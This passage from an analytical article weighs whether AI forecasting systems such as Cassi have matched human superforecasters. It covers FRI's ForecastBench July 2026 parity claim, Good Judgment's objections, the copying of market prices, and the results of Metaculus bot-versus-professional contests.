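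The evidence for parity is strongest for Cassi, though FRI applies the word to all four systems. Under the usual normal approximation, Cassi's p-value corresponds to a gap with superforecasters of about a quarter of a standard error, and the other three systems' p-values correspond to gaps of about one standard error. If those three gaps stayed the same size, about two and a half times as much data would make them significant at the 5% level.

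Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes. They decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The margin has to be narrow, because almost any forecaster would pass with a wide one, such as the 0.081 used in the 2024 paper on a crowd of 12 language models. FRI reported no such test in its announcement.

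However, the July result is more informative than a single failed test would be. In April, with almost the same human data, the tournament leaderboard showed the superforecasters as more accurate than each of the five best AI entries, by 3.0 to 3.7 points. The comparison could therefore detect gaps of about three points, although a new entry with fewer resolved questions is harder to judge. Cassi's gap in July was probably smaller than that, but the comparison could easily have missed a gap of one point.

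Metaculus found a similar result in its own contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). Wilson concluded only that the sample could not confirm the professionals' lead. Although the teams nearly tied, four of the ten professionals individually ranked above every bot.

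### When forecasters expected parity

In 2024, CAIS quoted Nate Silver as saying that superhuman AI forecasters were 15 or 20 years away. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues gave his estimate as 10 to 15 years, taken from a podcast on which the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two years instead. The two Silver figures may come from different conversations, but both put the date in the mid-2030s at the earliest. Counted from October 2025, Cowen's range runs from late 2026 to late 2027, so even his prediction was slightly late if FRI's July result holds.

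FRI made its own predictions by drawing a straight line through the best models' scores over time and extending it to the superforecasters' score.

| Published | Predicted date of overall parity | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026, using Brier scores | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
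| March 2026, using the Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

All four predicted dates were too late, though July 2026 falls inside every interval. The last prediction, made four months before the announcement, missed by the most. Two months of that error came from the change of scale. Lowering the Brier score from 0.12 to 0.10 adds 3.0 index points, and lowering it from 0.10 to 0.08 adds 3.3, so steady progress in Brier scores looks like accelerating progress on the index. A straight line fitted to the index misses this acceleration and gives a later date for parity with the superforecasters. Kučinskas and colleagues say they have no strong evidence that progress is more linear on one scale than on the other.

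FRI's separate trend lines for each question type were more accurate. In January they projected parity in June 2026 for dataset questions and August 2026 for market questions, one or two months after AI systems caught up. The overall date was later than both, probably because different systems led on each type and overall parity requires one system that does well on both.

People surveyed by FRI expected a longer wait. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others about the future of AI. In results published on 23 February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecaster score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Beating the score is stricter than parity, so July's result does not yet prove the superforecasters wrong.

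Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of those who expected an early date also doubted that it would mean much. One superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". The Cassi entry that took the lead on market questions is dated less than three months after the survey came out.

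## Objections to the parity result and the replies

Good Judgment thinks the age of the human forecasts is reason enough to doubt the parity claim. It also objects to the benchmark's questions and to systems that copy market prices. Cheap AI systems that matched its forecasters would threaten its business. FRI concedes some of Good Judgment's points, and public data are relevant to several others.

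### The 2024 baseline

Even on a basic Good Judgment project, 16 or more superforecasters usually work on each question, "red teams" challenge their reasoning, and everyone can revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment contrasts this with ForecastBench, where each question had about eight superforecasters. It also says that the superforecasters did not work in teams there, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently beat individuals.

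The complaint about teams is only partly right, because the superforecasters could confer during the second half of the survey. They had more opportunity to cooperate than Good Judgment describes, though less than its own forecasters get.

Another objection is that superforecasters could not update their forecasts. AI systems also submit one set of forecasts per ForecastBench round and cannot revise it, so the rule doesn't favour either side. But it means the parity result covers only one-off forecasts, and a client who follows a possible war for six months wants a forecast that changes with the news. People might be better at updating than AI systems, or they might be worse, because an AI system can rerun a question every hour for very little money.

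FRI accepts that the baseline is ageing, and Bastani and colleagues had already noted in October 2025 that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. The problem is worst for dataset questions, where comparing the two groups depends on older models that link them. Market questions don't need that link because FRI compares every forecaster with the market price.

Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' lead over the market came from a favourable mix of questions. Forecasters tend to do best against the market when its price is near 50%, and the 2024 set had more of these uncertain questions than later rounds. Reweighting the questions to match the later rounds raised the lead slightly, from 0.0173 to 0.0179 in Brier score, so the mix didn't help the superforecasters. The comparison still assumes that markets are as hard to beat now as they were in 2024, and only new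 human forecasts could test that.

The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because FRI compares a single model with the median of a group, and a group's median is usually more accurate than any particular member. A reader pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Bastani and colleagues had posted their October results, and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

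This objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because some of the leading systems of 2026 also combine several forecasts. Cassi combines several models, and xAI averaged eight forecasts in the version it described in January. But eight runs of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so averaging them is likely to help less than averaging the forecasts of eight people.

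FRI appears not to have published any results by early December from the superforecaster round it had planned for the autumn. Alexander, who had recently talked to people at FRI, was still citing the July post on 19 November. A new round would raise the question of whether superforecasters may use AI themselves, which mattered less in 2024. Good Judgment expects another one-off survey to "merely reset the clock". It would prefer a continuous public contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers nominate.

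### Which questions count

Both sides agree that dataset questions suit machines. Good Judgment says that even before AI, nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because meteorological models already did it. The company adds that AI teams can now prepare, since the question templates and data sources are public. For a question like the one about Abbeville, a team could write a program in advance to estimate from decades of weather records how often one July day is warmer than another. The superforecasters first saw these questions in 2024 and had no chance to practise.

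Preparation of this kind is legitimate, because the outcomes are still unknown and using past frequencies well is a large part of good forecasting. But a system tuned to a few templates may be no better at forecasting a coup, so a lead on dataset questions is weak evidence of general skill. FRI puts more weight on market questions for much the same reason.

Good Judgment argues that many market questions are really dataset questions "in market clothing". Its two examples, both from FRI's July post, are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database can settle the first, and a climate record can settle the second.

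The climate example is a good one, because temperatures in the preceding months are a strong guide to the answer. The football example is weaker, because two ageing players' goals in one tournament depend on their fitness, their opponents and their coaches' decisions. A database can settle the question afterwards, but it can also settle who won an election, and that doesn't make elections easy to forecast from past data.

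Good Judgment made the same complaint in April, before Cassi took the lead. But it also said then that market questions were the category closest to its clients' needs, and it called the superforecasters' lead on them "striking". In its July post, Good Judgment gave that category much less credit.

Dominus's data suggest a more serious problem with the market questions. About half have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd already considers them nearly settled, and a forecaster has little room to show better judgment. Long-range questions are also under-represented because many are still open.

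FRI acknowledges that superforecasters may keep an advantage on questions more complex than the benchmark's yes-or-no ones. These may include conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. According to Alexander, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and they were preparing a new test.

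### Copying the market price

A system can do fairly well on market questions by copying the freeze value, as GPT-4.5 largely did in 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Good Judgment complains that FRI's July post does not mention copying and that nobody has shown whether the new leaders forecast independently.

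Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by only copying market prices, and linked to the code. A forecaster that submits the due-date price on every market question has zero difference from the market, so its adjusted Brier score is the August anchor, 0.0769, or 72.3 on the Brier Index. The older freeze value scores 0.0076 worse, so a forecaster that copies it gets 0.0845, or 70.9 on the index. Dominus calls this the copier line.

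| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index (higher is better) |
| --- | --- |
| FRI's own model runs without the freeze value (median) | 51.5 |
| FRI's own model runs with the freeze value (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the freeze value | 70.9 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

FRI's own runs did little better than answering 50% every time when they weren't given a market price. Adding the price improved their scores enormously, but they would have done even better by repeating it unchanged. Cassi and the superforecasters scored well above both copying strategies, so copying alone cannot explain either result. They must have departed from the price and been right often enough when they did.

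The superforecasters also saw the market price, so using it does not count against Cassi in particular. A forecast close to the price was not necessarily copied from it. One anonymous entry, red-lizard, came within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions, but many prices are so close to 0% or 100% that a forecaster working independently would often give nearly the same number.

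Dominus also tested whether each of 527 entries was significantly better or worse than the market. Because some entries will look good by luck in so many tests, Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the results it flags. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test used the due-date price, which is harder to match than the freeze value in the question set. Even by the easier standard, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than the 70.9 scored by copying the freeze value.

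The superforecasters did not pass the corrected test either. Without the correction, both the superforecasters (p = 0.017) and Cassi (p = 0.004) beat the market. Dominus argues that these two results do not need the correction because FRI had already singled out Cassi and Good Judgment had already singled out the superforecasters.

This argument works for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as its benchmark before anyone knew their scores. It is much weaker for Cassi, because FRI singled out Cassi for a high score that came from largely the same data. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries have results compatible with no advantage over the market. Chance alone would push about two of those above the market in the uncorrected test, which matches the number observed.

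Some superforecasters in FRI's February survey had worried that a system could reach the superforecaster mark by luck. Good Judgment quotes one respondent: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." The top score among hundreds of entries probably overstates the top system's ability, and Cassi's one-point lead on market questions is small enough for that to matter. Luck is a less convincing explanation for why several developers' systems came close to the superforecasters at about the same time.

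A forecast that doesn't beat the market can still be valuable if it contains information that the price lacks. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), written by developers of forecasting systems, tries to measure this information. It first predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds a forecaster's probability and calculates the improvement in log-likelihood, which measures how well the predictions fit the outcomes.

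Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, adding a leading language model's forecast improved the fit by about 0.001 per question, which means it raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% of its value. The 2026 models added no more than the 2024 models. The superforecasters improved the fit by about 0.09, or about 9%, and their advantage remained when both groups were scored on the same questions.

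The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters and 56 questions in a single round, so it could easily be too high. The model figure comes mostly from FRI's own runs with standard prompts, not from systems like Cassi's. Outside teams' systems with search and other tools scored somewhat higher, but the authors consider that evidence fragile. The paper is good evidence that a language model with a simple prompt contributes little beyond the price. It appeared a month before the parity announcement and does not settle whether the best systems contribute more.

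### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a contest closer to the one Good Judgment wants, with people and bots answering the same new questions. It selects ten professional forecasters for their record on the site and compares them with the ten best bots. In the contest that ran from January to April 2026, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the two teams had 99 questions in common. About a third of these asked for a number or a choice among several options.

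The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. The forum reader had asked for this kind of comparison between crowds.

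For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bot team's probability and p is the professionals'. If the professionals gave 80% to something that happened and the bots gave 70%, the bots would score −13.4. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
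| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

In mid-2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, a gap that Metaculus found very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00001). Most of that gap had closed by spring 2026. The professionals still did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Wilson reports that the summer change was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.784).

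The spring interval rules out a professional lead of more than about five points, so the gap has shrunk since 2025, although these results don't prove that the teams are equal. The results also weaken one of Good Judgment's arguments. Its July post praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and cited the professionals' lead "by a large margin", but Metaculus published its spring analysis on 2 September under the headline *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

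The humans look better in individual rankings. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. By the forum reader's argument, the humans should have looked worse, because comparing individuals removes the benefit of the human crowd. One likely reason they didn't is that the professionals could read one another's forecasts, so each person's answer already drew on the group's knowledge.

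The ranking method also penalizes bots that miss questions, because it adds up scores instead of averaging them. The bot Preseen-Chestnut finished 15th in spring after answering only 71 of the 99 questions, but its average score was higher than those of six professionals.

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about 50 questions that is open to people and bots. According to Astral Codex Ten, people took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot led the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

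AI systems finished first and second in the Cup in September. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that an AI had never won it before. Luck matters a lot in a contest with fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so first place is weaker evidence than the team comparison. The winners were also not typical of language models. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results, reports that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions in the spring Cup.

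### The test on interest rates

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and Good Judgment's superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI system did about as well as the market, and the superforecasters did better than both. The AI system's forecasts came from a backtest with controls on what the model could know. Any later information that still leaked through would have helped the AI, so leaks can't explain why it failed to beat the market.

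The system's written reasons suggest that it stayed so close to the market because it drew on market forecasts. Before the April 2026 decision it "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and a week before the September 2025 meeting it used market probabilities as its starting point. The Fed cut rates at that meeting, as the superforecasters had predicted with 100% confidence. The market put the probability of a cut in the low 90s, and the system was below 90% for a time before it moved towards the others.

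The forecasts for that decision differed very little in accuracy. If an event happens, a 92% forecast has a squared error of 0.0064, compared with zero for a 100% forecast. The Fed also holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the whole test covers about 14 decisions.

The superforecasters' longer record is more persuasive. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarises an earlier Financial Times analysis in which they were on average 30% more accurate than futures prices on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as saying that they had also beaten the market in 2023. These forecasts came from Good Judgment's normal process, in which forecasters update their predictions, so they support its claim that the 2024 survey understates what its forecasters can do, at least on a subject they have followed for years.

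Good Judgment goes further and argues that an AI system anchored to market prices has to follow the market when it overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when traders decided that the Fed would stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. This may be a fair criticism of the system the Financial Times tested, but it doesn't apply to every system that uses prices. Cassi's system can keep a forecast that differs from the market price, and it scored higher than it could have by following the price.
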